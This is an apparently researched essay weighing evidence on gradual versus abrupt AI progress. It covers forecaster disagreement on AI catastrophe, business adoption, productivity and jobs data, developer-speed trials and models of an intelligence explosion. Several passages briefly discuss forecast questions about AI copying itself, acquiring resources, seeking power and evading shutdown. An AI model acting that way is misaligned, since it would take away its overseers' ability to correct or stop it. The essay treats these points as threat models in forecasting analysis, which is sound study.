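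Neither proof seems to have changed many minds about the larger question. Williams cites both and calls the second perhaps the most important advance in mathematics in a century, but keeps his doubts about speed and scale. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote that predates both proofs, called the normal-technology framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through self-improving AI. A mathematical proof isn't a discontinuity of that kind. The mathematics results probably favor the abrupt view a little, but they mainly show that both camps underestimated what AI could do.

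### A disagreement with numbers attached

The joint essay contains very few probabilities, so we can't use it to work out how much any one result should have changed anyone's mind. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), measured this directly. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

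Eleven participants were "concerned", and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. The other eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, and each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well. Yet the median skeptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose only from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new political attention to AI, not to anything the skeptics had said.

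The groups' dispute was about danger, but they also disagreed about speed. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median skeptic 2450. The skeptics therefore resemble the gradual camp in expecting very capable AI to take a long time to transform the world, though few people in that camp would expect it to take four centuries.

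The main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts that took about ten minutes each, and chose a few for longer work.

To compare them, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the event the crux asks about, then

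value = H(P(*U*)) − [P(*C*) × H(P(*U* | *C*)) + P(not *C*) × H(P(*U* | not *C*))]

where H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). H measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. It is highest at a probability of 50 percent and falls to zero when the answer is certain.

In one example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20 percent chance. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7 percent. Her uncertainty, measured with base-10 logarithms, is 0.2173 now and would average 0.2128 once she knew the answer. The question's value is the difference, 0.0045, or about 2 percent of what she would gain from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. This was about as valuable as the questions that ranked highest for the concerned group.

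A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together, so the researchers also calculated a "value of discrimination", which measures how much less two people would disagree once they had the answer. Ideally, people disagree about whether something will happen but agree on what it would mean. For example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and Bob puts it at 40 percent. She puts the chance of explosive economic growth by 2030 at 1 percent and he puts it at 44 percent. Both think catastrophe is 90 percent likely if the growth occurs and less than 1 percent likely if it doesn't, so they will nearly agree about catastrophe once they know whether the growth occurred.

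None of the real questions came near this ideal. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the disagreement by about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The median concerned participant gave this question a 25 percent chance of a "yes", and the median skeptic gave it 1 percent. But a "yes" would raise the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe only from 0.1 to 1 percent and leave the median concerned participant's estimate at 25 percent. The camps at the CSET workshop couldn't find near-term events on which they strongly disagreed. These groups found one, but neither expected to learn very much from it about the year 2100.

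On other questions the forecasts were closer. One asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture (a puzzle about whole numbers), an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The median concerned participant gave this a 10 percent chance and the median skeptic 20 percent. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so the answer now appears to be yes. With only eleven people in each group and ten minutes per forecast, the difference between the groups is weak evidence, but it does count against the idea that solving famous problems obviously vindicates the people who were worried about AI. The question had also ranked very low in value, at 0.3 percent of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic.

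A question about US economic growth was no more useful. The median concerned participant gave a 25 percent chance that growth would average at least 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2030, and the median skeptic gave 10 percent. Neither would have changed their estimate of the chance of catastrophe in response. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and danger, and many didn't think 4 percent growth would be especially surprising.

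For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the skeptics, those people were superforecasters. For the concerned participants, they were five named AI safety researchers, and the skeptics would learn nothing from those researchers changing their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the two groups disagree partly about how to reason. The skeptics relied more on the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

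Part of the result follows from arithmetic. A person's expected future probability has to equal their present one, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't think there is more than a 10 percent chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1 percent. Most skeptics were therefore bound to expect small changes, whatever the question. The researchers also valued each question separately, and several surprising answers together might close far more than 5 percent of the gap. The forecasts also weren't very stable. One question asked about two disasters in which AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people or do great damage. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37 percent. After about an hour's work on the same question, the median was 17 percent, which was lower than the group's starting estimate.

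### Testing the forecasters instead

If no single question can settle the argument, the two sides' forecasting records might help. In the institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI but disagreed about extinction. The median AI expert put its probability at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. AI's gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came in July 2025, earlier than both the experts' median forecast of 2030 and the superforecasters' of 2035.

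The experts also came closer on three AI benchmarks. But across all the questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. A record of good short-run forecasts may only show that the forecaster extended the trend, whereas the abrupt view is a claim about when the trend will stop being a good guide.

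Forecasts from 2025 show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared them with actual progress over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he judged that his own forecasts had also underestimated progress.

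This record favors people who expected AI capabilities to improve fast, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly the effects will follow.

### Were the questions too vague, or the people too similar?

The joint essay's six authors could agree partly because they used vague words. They thought saturation was "possible", would not be "that surprised" by failed bookings, and expected a world that looks "basically" the same. Nearly any outcome fits the first two statements. The claim that research would not accelerate "dramatically" before strong AGI is also vague. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because of AI, but the essay gives no way to decide whether a doubling is dramatic.

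More precise wording would help, but Rosenberg and colleagues found only weak cruxes even with precise questions. Precision can also make a question less useful. Both groups thought it important whether AI would come to seek power and avoid shutdown as a means to other goals, but a question that required four peer-reviewed demonstrations of such behavior had no value for the median person in either group. Some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce regardless of how dangerous AI was.

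Rival camps in consciousness research also design experiments together, and they have met a similar problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that searching for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of peripheral matters. A theory may also need extra assumptions to make any prediction at all, which leaves its supporters with little confidence in that prediction. Both AI camps could predict benchmark saturation, perhaps because it was peripheral to their dispute.

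The choice of participants also affected how much disagreement these searches found. The organizers of the 2023 project picked people for their ability to work with others, and the joint essay came from people who wanted to find common ground. In November 2025 the leading AI companies were claiming that they would automate AI research and reach superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, earlier than the median dates of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. If executives who believed those claims had talked with Narayanan and Kapoor, they would quickly have found a strong near-term disagreement.

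Opponents who work together on other questions also often change their minds only slightly, so the persistence of disagreement about AI may not be unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects about whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

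These objections weaken the claim that no near-term question could separate the two views, but not the narrower finding that well-informed people on both sides searched hard for a good one in 2023 and 2025 and failed to find it. The overlap was also specific to its time. If the same people repeated the workshop today, they could start with Lifland and Kokotajlo's newer forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

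## Adoption, productivity and jobs under each view

A superhuman AI researcher would first matter inside a few AI companies, but most public argument about the pace of AI concerns how many other firms use it, whether it makes their workers more productive, and how many jobs it eliminates. Narayanan's World Bank slides match each link in the gradual view's causal chain to a suitable kind of data: benchmarks for methods, uplift studies (experiments on how much AI helps people with a task) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for how firms and laws adapt.

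If the gradual view is right, AI's progress should be obvious in benchmarks but, for now, barely visible in economic indicators. We should expect nearly the same under the abrupt view until AI has automated AI research.

### Adoption

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they have recently used AI. As Tabarrok recounts in *AI and Employment* (2026), 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover AI used in any business function, not just in producing goods and services, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. Joining the two series would make this change of wording look like a boom in adoption.

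Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the share of all US businesses using AI, which rose from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. If the share kept rising in a straight line, half of US businesses would be using AI by about the end of 2029.

Large firms are further along in adopting AI. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data that seemed to show their AI use falling. A year later, Willison (2026) redrew the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that AI use had risen steadily since February at firms of every size, reaching 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 percent among those with 20 to 49. Because the survey question changed, we can't tell exactly what happened in between, but the decline clearly didn't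 last.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, reports a much higher figure, with 69 percent of firms actively using AI. The difference presumably comes from which firms answered and what they counted as use. But that use can be light. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, yet their average was 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

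Having access to AI, using it often and reorganizing work around it are therefore very different things, and most adoption figures capture only the first or a weak form of the second. A simple formula shows why the number of hours matters so much:

gain in overall productivity = share of work hours that use AI × gain in each of those hours

According to older figures in Narayanan's slides, about 40 percent of adults in the United States used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Together, these ranges imply that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. At that rate, every adult could use AI for a few minutes a day without any visible effect on national productivity. If AI were used in 35 percent of work hours, the gain would be almost 9 percent,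 even if the AI itself did not improve.

Fast uptake of a cheap app fits both views. An employee can start using a chatbot in minutes on a computer the firm already owns, whereas a factory owner who wanted electric power had to buy motors and wire the building. People on the gradual side can accept that first use spreads quickly and still expect firms to take decades to reorganize around AI. Narayanan cites the internet as a precedent. It took decades to carry most knowledge work and, in his judgment, had only small effects on productivity. People on the abrupt side expect AI to become more useful every year, so they would also expect more firms to use it.

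Both camps would probably have given the Census figures similar probabilities. A likelihood ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 seems reasonable, which is at most one deciban of evidence for either view.

### Why useful technology can lower measured productivity

Productivity figures are harder to interpret than adoption figures because a valuable technology can lower them at first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A technology with many uses, such as electricity or computing, delivers its full benefit only after firms redesign their processes, retrain their staff and build new software. National statisticians count the hours spent on this work, but they mostly don't count the result as output, because nobody sells a redesigned process. Measured productivity therefore drops below its true level while firms are investing. Later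 the investment produces goods and services that statisticians do count, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm assigns ten of them to reorganize its work around AI, so output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though those ten workers are building something worth another ten units. Once they finish, they return to production, and the 100 workers make 115 units a year. Measured productivity has now risen 28 percent from its low point, but the true gain is 15 percent.

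After correcting for unmeasured investment connected with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 percent higher than the official level.

The J-curve fits the gradual view well, since that view predicts a long period of reorganization before the payoff. It also makes weak data easy to excuse, because flat productivity could mean either that firms are investing heavily in AI or that AI isn't helping them much. Evidence of the investment itself would help tell these apart. Executives' use of AI for 1.5 hours a week is only a rough guide to what their firms are doing, but it suggests that many firms have barely started reorganizing around it.

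In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three, or just under 0.5 percent a year. They also expected output to rise by 0.8 percent and employment to fall by 0.7 percent, so about half of the productivity gain would come from having fewer workers. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

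Other evidence suggests the effect may already be larger in some industries. In slides, Levanon (2026), an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, describes US productivity growth as strong and "partly due to AI". The institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) points to finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. These industries make up more than 40 percent of US GDP and have kept growing while losing jobs since late 2022, so their output per worker must have risen. AI needn't be the reason, because a firm that hired too many people during the pandemic can raise its output per worker by letting the extra ones go.

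These estimates do little to distinguish the two views. A gain of half a percent a year could occur during decades of slow diffusion or in the last years before an abrupt change.

### Trials with software developers

Experiments can avoid some of these problems, because researchers decide who gets to use AI. The best-known one is now mostly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large software projects that they already knew well, with an average of five years' experience on each. The developers listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each, and the researchers, in effect, flipped a coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. They then estimated

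*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so that a value of −50 percent would mean AI cut the time in half.

AI made the developers' tasks take 19 percent longer, although they had expected it to shorten them by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20 percent. Economists had predicted a 39 percent reduction and machine learning researchers 38 percent. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere, since their developers knew the projects unusually well and the projects had very high standards.

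The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial (METR, February 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the estimates are probably too low, because AI had become so useful that people avoided working without it. Some developers refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation.

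Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 10 percent of the time, and one twenty-hour task that AI would finish in two. With AI, all ten tasks take 18.2 hours instead of 38, a saving of 52 percent. If the developer holds back the long task from the study, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10 percent.

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but their results are less reliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. Speed gains can exceed value gains because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an attractive dashboard for data that few people will look at. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March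 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial even though they believed it was speeding them up. The two groups were different people doing different work, but the contrast is a reason to discount the newer estimates too. METR's own staff, who know that trial well, reported the smallest gains of any group.

In its latest study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR no longer asked anyone to work without AI. It randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone does the same task, nobody can hold back tasks where AI helps most. But this was a pilot on a single task that a computer can score, and it compares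 two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied what happens to a whole firm when its programmers get faster, using data on about 700,000 workers at roughly 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI early with changes over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all. This comparison is valid only if all the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that they plausibly would have, because much of the difference in timing came from factors such as legal and security approval.

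Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out long programming tasks largely on their own, their engineers produced 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pieces of work for review. But the firms didn't complete significantly more software projects or features, and Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Much of the extra code got stuck in review, where colleagues took longer, wrote more comments and sent more of it back. There was also no sign that firms were finishing the same number of tasks but larger ones.

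This is close to what the gradual view predicts, a bottleneck that shifts from writing code to checking it. It isn't strong evidence for that view, because in the joint Asterisk essay the abrupt camp also expected such bottlenecks until strong AGI arrived. If we guess that the result had a probability of 0.6 on the abrupt view and 0.75 on the gradual view, the likelihood ratio of abrupt to gradual is 0.8.

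The slowdown in the 2025 trial might once have been stronger evidence, because *AI 2027* projected that AI would speed up research by half within a year. It has since lost most of its relevance, because results from the much weaker tools of early 2025 add almost nothing once we know how much the tools of late 2026 help. The newer results all suggest that AI is helping more, but none shows how much it speeds up AI research, which METR considers very difficult to measure by experiment.

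### Jobs

In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) describe a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, an organization that Gina Raimondo, who used to run the Commerce Department, helped to start. The report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

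The size of the gap depends on the assumed trend. A shortfall of 1.5 million is about 4.5 percent of the expected total and built up over roughly seven years. There would be no gap if, for reasons unrelated to AI, white-collar employment was going to grow about two thirds of a percentage point per year more slowly than the assumed trend after 2019.

The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible reasons for the fall in white-collar employment. The timing supports these explanations, because the fall began in late 2022 or early 2023, and even in September 2023 fewer than 4 percent of US businesses were using AI to produce anything. AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may well be prolonging it. Levanon also notes that the US working-age population has stopped growing and that immigration policy is holding back job growth.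 These factors explain slow hiring in general better than the lack of office jobs, since his slides also describe a shortage of blue-collar workers and high unemployment among young college graduates.

The best evidence that AI has played a role comes from comparing industries. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries where AI use is widespread was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. High interest rates affect every industry, so they can't easily explain the difference. But the industries that use AI most may also be the ones that hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, and those years are part of the average.

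Studies that look more directly for an effect of AI on employment have mostly not found one. Tabarrok reports that when the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 95.7 percent said it had made no difference. The rest were split almost evenly between more jobs and fewer. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted AI agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total staff. Their estimate for engineers alone was much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8 percent remained possible. The Census answers could miss some hiring that AI prevented, because a manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled might not think of that as an effect of AI.

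*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) looked at pay as well as employment. It used records of Claude use to identify the occupations that use AI most, and compared them with other occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023. The decline was largest among service workers and the lowest paid, and there was no significant effect on top earners. If AI were the cause, one would expect the decline to appear first in well-paid office work, so something else may be slowing wage growth.

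Slow hiring of beginners is compatible with both views. *AI 2027* predicted turmoil among junior programmers by late 2026. People on the gradual side also expect some occupations to shrink, but they doubt that a job disappears once AI can do its tasks. Narayanan gives the example of radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan doesn't think this is because radiologists still beat AI at some particular skill.

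The rival explanations also weaken the evidence in a way that we can calculate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of AI displacing a lot of white-collar hiring by 2026 was 40 percent on the abrupt view and 20 percent on the gradual view. If we could observe the displacement directly, the likelihood ratio would be 2. But we observe only a shortfall of jobs. Say this had a 90 percent chance of appearing if AI was displacing hiring, and a 50 percent chance if it wasn't, because of interest rates and the pandemic. Then

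P(shortfall | abrupt) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

P(shortfall | gradual) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

and the ratio is only 1.14. Better data on *why* firms aren't hiring would therefore be worth more than a more exact count of the missing jobs.

### What small and large effects would mean

National statistics would barely register the process that the abrupt view depends on, so it is mostly a mistake to dismiss that view because the economic data are weak, as people often do. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 10,000 researchers in a workforce of about 160 million, and each of them contributes ten times as much to output as the average worker. If AI doubled what they produce, US productivity would rise by about 0.06 percent, so an intelligence explosion could be well under way before economists noticed anything.

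A sudden economic boom would be easier to notice but also easy to misread. AI can already change much of office work if firms reorganize around it, and they might do so within a few years instead of a few decades. That would count against the gradual view's timetable but not its explanation, since the gains would still come from adoption and reorganization. The abrupt view also requires AI R&D to be automated. The table gives invented probabilities for the next two years, where "large" means effects on productivity or employment that nobody could miss.

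| Outcome | Abrupt view | Gradual view | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small effects | 90% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Large effects, with AI R&D automation | 8% | 1% | 8 |
| Large effects, without AI R&D automation | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only that the effects are large should combine the last two rows, which gives a ratio of 10 to 5, or 2. Finding out whether AI companies have automated their research would either quadruple that ratio or lower it below 1, which would count against the abrupt view. Economic data can't show whether they have, and outsiders have limited access to the companies' own data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment.

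## How smooth progress can come before an abrupt change

Even full access to AI companies' data might not show whether an abrupt change is coming, because progress can stay steady until it reaches a threshold, with little warning. This could happen in at least three ways. AI could take over the last tasks that hold research back, advances in AI could begin to speed up AI research itself, or AI could become reliable or cheap enough to replace people at many tasks within a short time.

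### The last human tasks

Suppose AI does a share *f* of research work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. The whole job then takes 1 − *f* of the time it used to, so

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

Under Amdahl's law, research goes twice as fast when the automated fraction of the work, *f*, is 0.5, five times as fast at 0.8, and ten times as fast at 0.9. If *f* rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, research takes five years to reach double speed but only four more to reach ten times its original speed. Research speeds up more each year even though automation advances at a constant rate, because each ten-point increase removes a larger fraction of the remaining work.

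When *f* is 0.5, research goes twice as fast whether AI can eventually do all of it or never more than 80 percent. Measuring the speed-up at that point therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two possibilities. Yet with the 80 percent limit, research can never go more than five times as fast, however good AI becomes at its share. Telling the two apart would require knowing something about the tasks AI can't do yet, and a record of the tasks it already does may contain very little information about them.

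The formula assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for too little work on another. That is probably too strict, since a researcher who can run a thousand cheap experiments needs less insight into which ones to run. Economists allow for this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), written σ, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI research. With unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks, the highest possible speed-up is

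ceiling = (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ = 0, tasks can't replace one another, and the ceiling is 1/(1 − *f*). Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 62 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | about 2,200 |

Progress therefore might not be gradual even if automation stopped permanently at 80 percent of tasks. Research could then reach at most five times its old speed if tasks are rigid, but up to 62 times at Tadepalli's central value, which few people would call gradual.

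Early data may not reveal σ either. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and supplies as much labor as the human researchers. Research then goes twice as fast whether σ is 0 or 0.5. The difference appears only if the company adds AI labor. Tripling it leaves the speed-up at 2 if tasks are rigid but raises it to 3 if σ is 0.5. (For σ = 0.5, the speed-up is 1/[*f*²/*X* + (1 − *f*)²], where *X* is AI labor as a multiple of human labor.)

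Tasks can also depend on one another through quality. In Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one bad task ruins the whole product. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can spend the time automation saves them on the remaining tasks.

For example, suppose a researcher has two hours for two tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the result is the two qualities multiplied together. Working alone, the researcher spends an hour on each and produces 1 × 1 = 1. If AI does one task at quality *q*, the researcher can spend both hours on the other, and the result is worth 2*q*. If AI does both, the result is worth *q*². Handing over one task raises the value once *q* passes 0.5, but handing over the second raises it further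 only once *q* passes 2. Between those points, AI becomes four times as good and the researcher still looks indispensable. Past 2, the value grows with the square of *q*, so its growth rate doubles even though AI is improving no faster than before.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers can earn more under partial automation, because automation raises the value of the tasks they still do. Rising pay for human researchers at AI companies is therefore weak evidence that the companies will always need them.

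Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and it may be scarcer than people. The same mathematics applies if it runs short. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The limit could be much lower or might not exist. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four leading AI companies for 2014 to 2024. Labor could replace computing power fairly easily in one version of its model, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

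The history of computing is the best argument for taking bottlenecks seriously. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet US economic growth stayed at about 2 percent a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of these bottlenecks, or "weak links".

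But the same formula shows why this precedent can't rule out a later abrupt change. If computers took over tasks amounting to 5 percent of the economy, and σ is 0.5, even infinitely fast computers would raise output by only 11 percent. No one has yet observed an economy where that share is 90 percent.

### The feedback loop

So far, faster research has had no effect on the number of AI researchers or on the difficulty of the next discovery. Models of an intelligence explosion usually include both, with an equation that economists developed to study innovation:

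d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves, *R* is research input and δ is a constant. λ measures how well research runs in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β), which rises with research input and falls as easy improvements run out.

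The returns parameter is *r* = λ/β. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research input.

While people do most of the research, software progress follows the same kind of curve whether *r* is above or below 1. If a company's research input doubles every year, its software doubles in efficiency every 10 months at *r* = 1.2 and every 15 months at *r* = 0.8. Both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic chart.

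Under full automation, however, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. If parallel research has no diminishing returns (λ = 1), that factor is about 0.89 at *r* = 1.2 and about 1.19 at *r* = 0.8.

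Suppose the first doubling takes four and a half months. The second takes 4.0 months at *r* = 1.2 and 5.4 at *r* = 0.8, a difference of about six weeks that measurement error could easily hide. But ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 28 months at *r* = 1.2 and more than nine years at *r* = 0.8. The two cases can look alike before full automation and for some months after it.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster example. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast in about a year and a half. The paper's λ is the average of estimates from three fields of AI, but a value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, and most models assume the opposite. If λ is set to 1 and *r* is kept at about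 1.4, the tenfold speedup takes nearly two years. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on λ.

In this model, software efficiency reaches infinity by a fixed date for any *r* above 1, though nobody seems to expect that literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that it can't happen unless the time to get from one AI to a better successor shrinks toward zero. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. In the example with *r* = 1.2, the fifth doubling would already have to take less than three months. Companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, and each new generation could bring a larger gain, so growth could still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on a particular date.

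The loop can also start and then stall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts", in which AI greatly improves one part of training but can't improve another. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI cuts what one of them needs to a tenth, total efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, efficiency would only double. The first months of a spurt could look much like the start of an explosion.

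### How well anyone knows *r*

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research, with *r* between 1 and 4. Tadepalli's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* compares later and earlier estimates, including Ho and Whitfill's (2025) for language models and computer vision. The figure for the cost of running models is Tadepalli's own.

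| Basis of the estimate | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Three of the four ranges include 1, and the language-model range only just excludes it. These figures slightly favor an explosion, if we take them at face value.

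Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input, and they know neither rate well. Suppose efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, close to Tadepalli's central estimate. Then *r* is 1.43 if research input grows 1.9-fold a year, but 0.8 if it grows 3.2-fold. Tadepalli considers both input figures plausible.

Ho and Whitfill measured research input partly by counting published papers. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design used in computer vision before it was used in language models. Their data on output were no better, since they had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume it was constant.

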